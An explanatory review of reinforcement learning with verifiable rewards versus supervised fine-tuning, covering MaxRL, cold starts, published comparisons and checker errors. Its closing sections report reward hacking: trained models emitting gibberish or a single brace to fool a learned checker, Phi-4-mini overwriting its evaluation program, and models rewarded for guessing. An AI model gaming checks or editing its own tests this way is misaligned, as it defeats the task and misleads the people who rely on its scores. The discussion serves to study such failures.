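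The training code can't compute p, but it can estimate the gradient of log p from samples. By the policy gradient, ∇p equals p times the average SFT direction over correct samples, so the gradient of log p, which is ∇p/p, is just that average. The method, MaxRL, therefore adds up the SFT directions of the correct samples and divides by the number of correct samples, while the ordinary policy gradient divides by the number of all samples. With N samples, the result is on average exactly the gradient of the series cut off after N terms. More samples therefore bring the objective closer to log p, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning they only reduce noise.

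MaxRL also subtracts a baseline. In the version Tajwar and colleagues used, an attempt's score is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the mean. If two of eight attempts are right, each right attempt scores +3 and each wrong one scores −1. The ratio between these scores is the same in GRPO, so the two methods differ only in how much weight they give each problem.

| Probability of solving the problem | Ordinary policy gradient | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 terms | Exact log p |
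| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to hard problems and just as much to very easy ones. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that the extra weight on easy problems contributes to falling pass@k, but they have not tested this.

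The first test of MaxRL was on image classification, where the exact likelihood can also be computed. With enough samples, MaxRL closely followed exact maximum likelihood training, while the ordinary policy gradient made almost no progress from a low starting accuracy. In a maze task with a million different training mazes, MaxRL with 4 samples per maze beat a version of the ordinary policy gradient with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128.

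The results on GSM8K were less one-sided. Tajwar and colleagues trained a 360-million-parameter model on the same problems for up to 50 epochs. GRPO and the ordinary policy gradient reached their best pass@1 after about 10 epochs, when MaxRL was still behind. MaxRL overtook them at about 30 epochs and finished higher. Its pass@k stayed above the starting model's for much of the run, while the other two methods' pass@k fell far below that level. A developer with a small budget might therefore prefer one of the faster methods.

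They also trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 samples per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL's pass@1 matched or exceeded GRPO's. Its pass@k at large k was higher than both GRPO's and the starting model's in seven of eight comparisons. With a perfect checker to pick out right answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same success rate.

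Whether log p is the better objective depends on what the model is for. Under log p, raising the success rate on one problem from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it on another from 50% to 100%. A user who asks once would much prefer the second improvement, but someone who can check many attempts may gain a lot from the first. The experiments suggest that the conflict is often mild, because focusing on hard problems early in training later improves ordinary accuracy too. But the method of Chen, Raventós and colleagues, which also weakens training on easy problems, lowered pass@1 on worked solutions.

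### When every attempt fails

All methods that reward sampled answers need at least one success. If eight attempts at a problem all fail, the policy gradient estimate is zero, every GRPO advantage is zero, and MaxRL skips the problem. For a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, this happens in more than 99% of groups of eight. Researchers call this the cold-start problem, and it is a major reason SFT usually comes first.

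SFT does not have this problem because someone else supplies the solution. It also has a connection to the probability of being right. Since accuracy is at least the probability of a correct reference,

−log Accuracy(x) ≤ −log p(reference | x)

So the imitation loss is an upper bound on the loss that MaxRL approximates. The bound is often loose. In the pen problem, for example, the imitation loss is 2.1 and the other loss is 0.1. But lowering the imitation loss can help a model that almost never succeeds to succeed more often.

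Lin and Ie (2026), in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?*, analyse how long this takes. They use a family of losses based on the Tsallis logarithm, a generalised logarithm from statistical physics:

ℓ = (1 − P^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

P is the probability that the model gives the reference answer after its own reasoning. With q = 0 the loss is 1 − P, the objective of ordinary RLVR, and as q approaches 1 it becomes −log P. The formula is the same as that of Li, Qiu and colleagues' family, with α = 1 − q, but it applies to the whole answer and does not constrain the wording of the reasoning. The gradient is the accuracy gradient multiplied by 1/P^q.

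A larger q speeds up the start of training. If the model learns in very small steps, P grows at a rate of P^(2−q) times a factor that depends on the model. If that factor stays at one, the time to reach a 50% success rate is as follows, in arbitrary units.

| Starting probability | q = 0 | q = 0.75 | q = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 998 | 18 | 6 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 billion | 707 | 20 |

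The time grows in proportion to 1/P when q = 0, but only in proportion to the logarithm of 1/P when q = 1. Lin and Ie see this as explaining the usual training sequence, in which SFT (q = 1) gets the model started and RLVR (q = 0) continues from there.

The calculation assumes that the exact gradient is available, so a larger q alone does not help if every sampled answer is wrong. Lin and Ie avoid this problem by sampling only the reasoning from the model. The training code then appends the reference answer and computes the probability the model assigns to that answer. This probability may be tiny, but it is never exactly zero, so reasoning that makes the answer slightly more likely can still get credit.

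They tested the method on FinQA, which asks for calculations from financial reports, and on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The models saw only the question, with no instructions on the task or the answer format. For Qwen3-0.6B, the estimated P was at most one in 100 million for every question in the first batch. GRPO stayed at zero on all three tests, as did the new method with q at 0.5 or below. On FinQA, the model reached 30.5% with q = 0.75 and 21.9% with q = 1. Qwen3-8B needed a q of at least 0.85 to rise above zero.

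This cold start was partly artificial, since the models had to discover the required format. When Lin and Ie put instructions in the prompt and accepted any response whose last marked answer was right, GRPO brought the smaller model to 30.1% on FinQA, about the same as their new method. They did not compare their method with SFT followed by RLVR, because they were interested in cases with no worked solutions.

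Their GRPO runs also show how much harm an overly strict checker can do. For Qwen3-8B with instructions, they first used a reward that required the answer to match an exact string. The model received no reward during training, although a more lenient check found 18.7% of its FinQA answers correct. With the lenient check as the reward, it reached 46.9%.

A high q has a disadvantage when some reference answers are wrong, because the factor that speeds up learning from rare successes also speeds up learning of wrong answers to which the model rightly assigns low probability. Lin and Ie replaced 20% of the FinQA training answers with answers to other questions. Accuracy fell from 21.9% to 15.6% with q = 1, but only from 30.5% to 29.6% with q = 0.75. Most of these results come from single runs, but the difference is large and in the predicted direction. The same problem applies to MaxRL, whose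 weights approach those of q = 1 as the number of samples grows.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero could do without SFT because the pretrained model already solved 15.6% of AIME problems. At that rate, a group of 16 attempts at one problem would contain at least one success 93% of the time.

Most projects combine several remedies. Rastogi, Dharashivkar and Varma (2025) describe one combination in *Aryabhata*, a report on a 7-billion-parameter model for an Indian engineering entrance exam. They sampled four solutions to each of about 130,000 questions. They used the questions with at least one correct solution for SFT, starting with the easiest, and the other 31,470 for RLVR. During RLVR, they increased the group size from 8 attempts to as many as 64 when the model did badly. If the model solves a question on 2% of attempts, going from 8 attempts to 64 raises the chance of at least one success from 15% to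 73%.

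## Does training on checked answers produce more correct answers than imitation?

When a model can learn only from its own attempts, RLVR has made it more accurate than running SFT on the attempts that passed a checker. When a stronger model has already solved the problems, SFT on its solutions often produces a more accurate model with much less compute, at least for problems like those in the training set. Published comparisons can seem to contradict each other because they control for different things. The most important difference is whether SFT had a stronger model's solutions to imitate.

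### The same model, problems and checker

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is SFT on the model's own correct solutions. Each problem asks for one number, such as a count or a median, computed by filtering and transforming a range of integers. Both methods started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used the same problems, checker and response length limit. For rejection sampling, the base model wrote 192 solutions to each problem before training began. GRPO sampled 64 solutions from the current model at each of 300 steps. With 100 training problems, each method therefore sampled 19,200 solutions. The table gives accuracy on 300 test problems, on which the base model scored 67.3%.

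| Training problems | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 easy problems | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| 100 problems of mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| The 73 mixed problems that the base model sometimes solves | 66.9% | 77.8% |

Poor tuning of SFT is an unlikely explanation, because Chaudhry tried nine settings for each rejection-sampling run and only one recipe for GRPO. The two methods differed most on the hardest third of the test. The model solved 29% of those problems before training, 23% to 30% after rejection sampling, and 41% to 58% after GRPO. In the mixed set, only 595 of the 7,961 correct solutions came from hard problems, so SFT mostly trained the model on what it could already do. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all succeed, which shifts its training towards harder problems.

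GRPO's advantage might then come from this implicit choice of data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, takes this view and tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT data. But in Chaudhry's experiment, restricting rejection sampling to the 73 informative problems did not help. Three rounds of sampling new solutions from the partly trained model raised accuracy from 66.9% to 70.1%, about 30% of the distance to GRPO. The rest of the gap may come from GRPO's much more frequent sampling or from its use of wrong attempts. The experiment does not separate these two explanations, and it covers only one artificial task and one small model.

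Both methods in that comparison depend on a checker. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) compares RLVR, which rewards correct answers, with SFT that imitates synthetic written reasoning. It uses abductive problems, which ask for the best explanation of some observations. Both methods used the same base model, training problems and response format. With Qwen3-4B, RLVR did better on every held-out task. With a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1, it did better on 9 of 11.

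*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports an even worse result for SFT. Training on reference proofs made the model worse at both tasks, repairing annotations and writing verified code. With reinforcement learning that gave each attempt a reward of one or zero, the model reached 75.2% and 71.0%. However, the reference proofs show finished work, while the model has to decide what to change when a proof fails, so demonstrations of repairs might have worked much better.

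### Performance under changed rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of the two methods. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on the card game that Jin and colleagues later used, with the same change in card values between training and test. In their second task, the model navigated city streets using compass directions in training and relative directions, such as "slightly left", in the test. The prompt states the current rule in both tasks. They also tested changes in the images, using cards of the other colour or routes in other cities. SFT and reinforcement learning started from the same fine-tuned model, and both methods used equal compute in the comparisons with changed rules.

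| Changed test | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card game in text, new card values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game in images, new card values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation in text, relative directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation in images, relative directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Card game in images, other colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
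| Navigation in images, other cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The two rows on relative directions give accuracy per step. A model that knows how to navigate will still fail at almost every step if it keeps writing "northeast" when the rule allows only relative directions, so the fall to 1.3% probably doesn't mean that the model forgot how.

"Memorizes" is a little too strong as a general description of SFT. Jin and colleagues found that accuracy under the new card values rose early in SFT and fell only later, so the result depends on when training stops. The reinforcement learning also differed from ordinary RLVR, because the checker returned comments in words and the model could then revise its answer. In the text version of the card game, accuracy under the new rule rose by 5.99 points when training allowed ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 points with one round and the same compute.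 Much of the advantage in this game may therefore come from practice in using feedback.

In the image version of the card game, Chu and colleagues found that SFT fell behind reinforcement learning even when tested on the training rule, and ten more runs with other settings did not fix this. As SFT continued, the model also became worse at reading the cards. They suspect that SFT overfits to the many reasoning tokens and neglects the few that name the cards. They did not test this explanation, but the imitation loss allows such neglect because it weights all tokens equally.

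Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed SFT first. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base Llama model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the checker could not extract an answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero did not need SFT first, which they attribute to its different base model. After too much SFT on the old rule, reinforcement learning could not restore accuracy under the new one.

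### Copying a model that learned from rewards

The strongest evidence for imitation comes from *DeepSeek-R1*, for which DeepSeek trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B. One copy had more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. The other had only SFT on solutions from the DeepSeek-R1 model, about 800,000 examples according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

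| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Imitation can outperform reinforcement learning with far fewer than 800,000 examples. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) fine-tuned the same base model on 920 examples from DeepSeek-R1 and compared the result with three published models that other teams had trained from that base by reinforcement learning alone.

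| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 16.8% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 920 | 61.2% | 50.0% | 34.6% |
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 17,000 | 50.6% | 32.9% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning (ORZ) | 57,000 | 41.9% | 33.3% | 20.9% |
| Reinforcement learning (SimpleRL) | 8,000 | 27.3% | 10.2% | 5.4% |

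The 920 training problems included old AIME problems, so the training set was unusually close to two of the tests. The gap is still large, and the fine-tuned model also led on AIME 2024 when given eight attempts per problem, scoring 82.7% against 71.3% for the best of the other models.

These comparisons use the same base model but give SFT a teacher that the other runs lack. DeepSeek-R1 is a larger model that learned to solve such problems through reinforcement learning with outcome rewards, combined with stages of SFT. Its solutions contain the results of a long search in which a checker's output determined what was reinforced, and the student gets those results without repeating the search. The experiments show that a smaller model can learn with less compute from a good teacher than from its own attempts, but not that imitation could have produced the teacher. The DeepSeek developers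 draw a similar conclusion and expect that further advances may still need stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning can also work when the model has not learned from a reasoning model, even indirectly through its pretraining data. One experiment used Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, before the first reasoning model, so its pretraining data can't have included reasoning traces from one. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it significantly outperformed GPT-4o and Qwen's own instruction-tuned version.

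### A physics test of both methods

Woodward and colleagues make a more controlled comparison. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on about 1,000 easy problems in quantum field theory, once with GRPO and once with SFT on traces by Qwen3-30B-A3B. They kept only traces that reached the right result, so both methods use the same kind of checker. The methods differ in whether the student or a teacher wrote the text.

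| Test problems | Before training | After GRPO | After SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic, easy | 39.4% | 54.1% | 58.4% |
| Synthetic, medium | 26.7% | 43.2% | 45.4% |
| Adapted from textbooks and courses | 8.8% | 14.4% | 10.1% |
| Adapted from physics preprints | 19.1% | 25.0% | 19.5% |
| TPBench, a private set by physicists | 25.7% | 31.4% | 29.0% |

SFT did better on problems from the same generator as the training set, and GRPO did better on problems written by people. GRPO's advantage is clear on the textbook and preprint problems, but on TPBench it is small enough to be chance. None of the rows account for how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

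SFT's lead on the easy problems also depends on the teacher. Traces from gpt-oss-120B gave 50.4% and traces from Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gave 47.3%, both below GRPO's 54.1%. The teacher whose traces worked best solved the fewest problems itself. Woodward and colleagues suggest that its reasoning most resembled the student's, which agrees with Chandra and colleagues' finding that familiar text is easier to learn from.

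The two methods used very different amounts of compute. GRPO used about 280,000 sampled attempts to reach the chosen checkpoint, while the SFT data came from five teacher attempts per problem and each SFT run took between one and five hours. For a developer who wants a model to do well on a known kind of problem, SFT was clearly the better use of compute here.

SFT also lengthened the model's failed attempts from an average of 9,406 tokens to 12,477, which Woodward and colleagues attribute to the verbosity of the demonstrations. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), SFT on the outputs of gpt-oss-120B made a model worse at mathematics, which the paper attributes to narrow training overwriting earlier skills.

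### When demonstrations do nearly all the work

On some tasks, RLVR adds almost nothing to SFT. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on diagnosing faults in AI training jobs from settings and log excerpts. The checker gives partial credit for the fault, the quantities computed and the corrected settings. On the hard test set, the average score was 0.309 before training and 0.828 after SFT on 1,200 model answers. GRPO after SFT reached 0.830, and GRPO without SFT reached only 0.325.

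The answer format probably favoured imitation. A response consists of fault codes, numbers and settings in a fixed structure, so there is little room for harmless variation in wording. The imitation loss therefore mostly penalises actual mistakes, unlike in a long worked solution. The demonstrations were also perfect, because the program that generated the problems supplied the answers.

Sagtani and Garg suggest that GRPO added so little because the model tended to repeat its mistakes after SFT. On 95 of the 160 hard problems that it had not fully solved, three attempts received identical scores, which gave GRPO no training signal. The experiment was also very small, with a single run of 60 steps and 7,680 sampled attempts, compared with more than five million in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. The result is good evidence that SFT can be sufficient for such a task, but we can infer little from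 it about what a longer RLVR run would add.

*DeReason* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a broader set of experiments on general science and engineering questions. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model used samples very inefficiently and consistently did worse than SFT on responses of only moderate quality. Reinforcement learning after SFT improved the results further.

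### New abilities or more reliable ones?

RLVR can raise pass@1 without enabling a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this across several model families, algorithms and kinds of problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models solved more problems when both had many attempts. The base models were also already reasonably likely to produce the reasoning that the trained models used. The paper concludes that RLVR is limited to abilities the base model already has, whereas imitating a stronger teacher can add new patterns of reasoning.

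The same thing happened on a small scale in Chaudhry's counting task. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 98.0% of 100 test problems and the GRPO models solved about 96%, no real difference. With one sampled attempt, accuracy rose from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%. The lack of improvement at 64 attempts is a limit on what RLVR teaches more than an objection to using it, since a person who asks once gets a correct answer much more often.

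Success over a very large number of attempts can also overstate what a base model knows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time.

Researchers disagree about whether the limit is fundamental. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems in a suitable order can take a model beyond its base. *Select and Improve* (2026) distinguishes between reinforcement learning that selects among strategies the model already has and reinforcement learning that improves one of them. In its experiments on finite-field arithmetic, which uses a limited set of numbers, improvement occurred only when the training problems were harder than those in the SFT data. A Carnegie Mellon University study, which the training site DAIR.AI Academy summarises under the title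 *Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL Interplay*, similarly found real gains in pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the problems were at the edge of the model's ability.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) sets up a stricter test. A small model learns to shorten strings of symbols one replacement at a time, and is then given strings that need more replacements than its response limit allows. The old method can't solve these no matter how many samples are drawn, so the model has to find a shorter route.

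These replies use artificial tasks, where researchers can control exactly what the model saw in pretraining. They make it plausible that RLVR can extend a model's abilities under the right conditions, but they don't show how often ordinary training runs meet those conditions. The choice of algorithm also seems to matter, since MaxRL usually raised pass@k above the starting model's.

### Gains from random rewards

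Accuracy can rise after RLVR even when the reward contains no information about correctness. Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

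This is surprising because random rewards are unrelated to the text of an attempt, so training on them should raise and lower the probability of every kind of solution equally often, and the effects should cancel out. *Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations.

One factor is clipping, which limits how far a single update can move a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, so it has no effect because probabilities can't exceed 1. Clipping can therefore favour what the model already tends to write, and Qwen's tendency to reason in the style of computer code happens to work well on these problems.

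Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark it had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with meaningless rewards switches the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers.

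The third explanation is the strength of the starting model. Its supporters calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to matter, and they find gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds a comparison with SFT, which has no clipping, by training successive checkpoints of a model on full worked answers or on the same answers with all numbers hidden. Full answers began to help at earlier checkpoints than answers without numbers did, much as more informative rewards began to help earlier than less informative ones in reinforcement learning. The comparison is only qualitative, but it suggests that a sufficiently developed model can gain from worked answers even when the numbers are hidden.

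A gain after RLVR thus doesn't show that the correctness signal caused it. Chaudhry included the necessary controls, with one run each. When the model always chose the most probable token, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy on the mixed counting problems from 67.3% to 78.7%. A formatting reward, given for stating any explicit final answer, lowered it to 63.7%, and a random reward lowered it to 47.7%. When Chaudhry sampled the answers instead, the formatting reward alone raised accuracy from 42.5% to 60.3%, more than half the gain from rewarding correct answers. Correctness clearly mattered in this experiment, but a study that measured only sampled accuracy, without the controls, would have overstated its effect.

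### Conditions that favour each signal

Imitation works better when a capable teacher is available, the student can follow its style, and users will ask about problems like those in the training set. It is also a better starting point when the model almost never succeeds. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model had to apply five operations to a string in sequence. Direct GRPO never sampled a correct answer, even with twice the generation budget, while GRPO after a short stage of SFT improved steadily. On a programming task where direct GRPO did make progress, GRPO after SFT reached 55.6% with half the budget, compared with 54.3% for direct GRPO with the full budget.

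RLVR has the advantage when the model succeeds sometimes but not reliably, when no better teacher exists, or when the model must handle problems unlike those in the demonstrations. It also needs a task on which checking is much easier than solving. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy (2026) examines a related setting, human preference data, and why reinforcement learning often beats direct training on a fixed set of examples there. The best-supported explanation was that a simple judge takes little data to learn, and that reinforcement learning then has to consider only the models that satisfy such a judge. This benefit should disappear when a right answer is as hard to recognise as to produce.

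A developer who already has a fine-tuned model can use a little compute to estimate whether RLVR would have a training signal, by sampling about eight attempts at each training problem and counting the problems on which the attempts' scores differ. If there are few such problems, harder problems or better demonstrations are a more sensible next step.

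## What can a correctness check still get wrong?

An outcome reward depends on whether a checker accepts the final answer, so a flawed solution can still earn it. On the pen problem, "14 boxes of 12 pens make 158 pens. 158 − 20 = 138" would pass despite its two errors. Checkers also reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones, and a model in training can learn to write whatever the checker accepts. Even a perfect checker encourages guessing if a wrong answer is scored no lower than an admission of ignorance.

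### Right answers from invalid steps

Measuring how often right answers come with wrong steps requires checking every step, which is hard for solutions in ordinary language. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using iGSM, a generator of artificial school problems. In a typical problem, the solver must work out how many organs a salt marsh has from some facts about its manatees. iGSM records which quantities each problem contains and how they depend on each other, so a program can check that each step of a solution uses the right quantities, that the arithmetic is right, and that the last step defines the quantity in the question.

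The team trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch to imitate valid solutions of up to 15 operations, with no reward for right answers. They then tested it on 4,096 new problems at each level of difficulty.

| Operations needed | Accuracy | Right answers | Right answers with an invalid solution | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 98.8% | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
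| 23 | 58.0% | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

An outcome check would accept all 750 invalid solutions in the last row. The program could not parse 352 of them, and some of these may contain only a formatting error. Another 384 look fine on their own, and the program detects the error only by comparing them with the problem. Usually, a step uses the wrong quantity. These 384 alone make up 16% of the right answers at 23 operations. In many of them, the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one, or a later step multiplied the error by zero.

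Such coincidences are more common in iGSM than in ordinary arithmetic because iGSM keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. That leaves 23 possible answers, and the answer is zero in about 15% of problems. The rise with difficulty therefore matters more than the exact percentages. At 23 operations, the share of right answers with invalid solutions was also fairly stable. It was again about 32% in a second training run, which reached only 47% accuracy, and 29% with twice as much training.

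Because the model learned by imitation, the experiment shows what an outcome check would accept, but it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning makes invalid steps more common. GRPO compares each attempt with others, so it would discourage an invalid step that usually led to a wrong answer, but not one that nearly always happens to give the right answer.

In another experiment, the team scrambled the tokens at the start of each training solution, and the model learned to write scrambled openings itself. None of its solutions passed the step check, but it still answered 98.5% of the 15-operation problems correctly, about the same as the model trained on clean solutions. A check of only the final answers would therefore score the two models about equally, even though a student trying to follow the working would notice the difference.

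### Right answers that the checker rejects

Most mathematics checkers use rules to extract the final answer, tidy its format and compare it with a reference answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on model responses to problems from four training sets. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the ground truth, and these agreed closely with human judgements on a sample of 1,000. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but the checkers also rejected 14% of right answers on average, and up to 22% on the hardest dataset. They handle units poorly, for example, and may reject "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours".

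The problem grew as models got stronger, because stronger models solved problems whose answers were more complicated to write down. *TinyV* (2025) identifies ordinary words in the response or the reference as the main cause of false rejections. *TinyV*'s audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct, according to *Checking the Checkers*. This figure is higher than Huang and colleagues' 14% partly because it is a share of all rejected responses, while theirs is the share of correct answers that were rejected.

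Many rejections have trivial causes. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote nearly 5,000 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were meant to handle. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures for one common configuration. Models produce such variants less often than Xin's program did, so these figures are not error rates for real training runs. But the results show that two papers using different checkers can report different accuracies for the same responses.

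When the checker rejects a correct solution, training makes the model less likely to produce that solution. The model also has to imitate form to some extent, because it must learn which way of writing 138 the checker accepts. To reduce such errors, Huang and colleagues had a 1.5-billion-parameter language model review every answer that the rules rejected. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% accuracy on six benchmarks when trained with this combined checker, compared with 55.0% with the rules alone, but training took about a quarter longer.

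### Wrong answers that the checker accepts

Language models used as checkers accept wrong answers more often than rule-based checkers do. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared the two kinds on one response to each of 500 math problems. The rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 responses and wrongly accepted none, while the language model wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. On a problem asking for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, the language model accepted a response that had copied the sum incorrectly and left the answer box empty.

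Rules can also be too lenient. One of Xin's four checkers accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference, which is sensible for decimals but lets 16,801 pass when the answer is 16,800. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more.

In programming, the tests may not cover the case in which the code fails. *Checking the Checkers* describes an attack on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, the attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests. The attacker was looking for gaps in the tests, so an ordinary model would pass with a wrong patch less often. Weak tests do not always damage training. In one of the reviewed studies, they raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out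 problems by only 0.20.

### Models that learn to exploit the checker

Whether errors damage training depends largely on whether the model can learn to cause them. Suppose a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b, whatever the response looks like. Then

average reward = a + (1 − a − b) × r

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a = 0.10 and b = 0.14, right answers earn 0.86 on average and wrong ones 0.10. The difference is 0.76 instead of 1, so training still moves in the right direction, but with a weaker signal. If a and b add up to one, the verdicts carry no information.

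*Checking the Checkers* reviews an experiment that flipped the verdicts on 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a math benchmark, compared with 75.9% with accurate verdicts. It learned nothing when half the verdicts were wrong, so its gains depended on the information in the verdicts, unlike those of the Qwen model that improved with random rewards. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy collapsed with only 30% of the verdicts flipped.

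Suppose the checker accepts every response that contains a certain word. A response with the word always earns the full reward, while a response without it earns the reward only when the answer is right. Training therefore makes the word more likely until almost every response contains it. In a controlled test, training with a checker that accepted any response containing "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When the word earned the reward only half the time, the model did not adopt it, because solving the problem earned more reward on average.

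Models find such tricks on their own. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to check answers, which made it more accurate on labelled examples. When they used it to review rejected answers during reinforcement learning, the training reward jumped after about 450 updates, while GPT-4o's scores for the same responses fell steeply and test accuracy eventually collapsed. The model being trained had learned to output a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long run of gibberish, because the checker often accepted these.

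Checkers that output only a verdict mostly resisted the tricks that easily fooled checkers that wrote out their reasoning first. In a training run with a verdict-only checker, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. A developer can use the same comparison as a routine safeguard by regularly sending a sample of responses to an independent judge and stopping training if the two scores diverge.

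If a model can edit the tests that grade it, it may learn to do that instead of solving the problem. In an experiment reported in *Checking the Checkers*, Phi-4-mini overwrote its evaluation program in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. Models can also pick up this habit through imitation. In another experiment, six models learned from worked solutions, only 1.2% of which contained such cheating. Two of them began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed.

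### All-or-nothing grading rewards guessing

Even if the checker never errs, a model can also earn more reward by guessing than by saying "I don't know", as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Suppose a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score is p if it answers and 0 if it doesn't. Answering is better whenever p is above zero, even if the model is nearly certain to be wrong.

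They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If the instructions ask for an answer only when the model is more than t confident, a wrong answer should cost t / (1 − t) points. The expected score is then

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t.

| Required confidence | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 30% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
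| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.80 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.00 | −1.00 |

The grading rule can change which of two models looks better. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right, while another gets 55 right and says it doesn't know the other 45. The first scores higher on ordinary accuracy, 60 to 55, but if each wrong answer loses a point, the second scores higher, 55 to 20. Kalai and colleagues direct their proposal mainly at benchmarks because developers choose models by benchmark scores.

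The same arithmetic applies to rewards in training. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times, guessing correctly once, guessing wrongly six times and answering "I don't know" once. Under GRPO with an ordinary outcome reward, the correct guess has an advantage of +2.65, and the wrong guesses and "I don't know" all have −0.38. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, "I don't know" has an advantage of +0.90 and the wrong guesses have −0.54.

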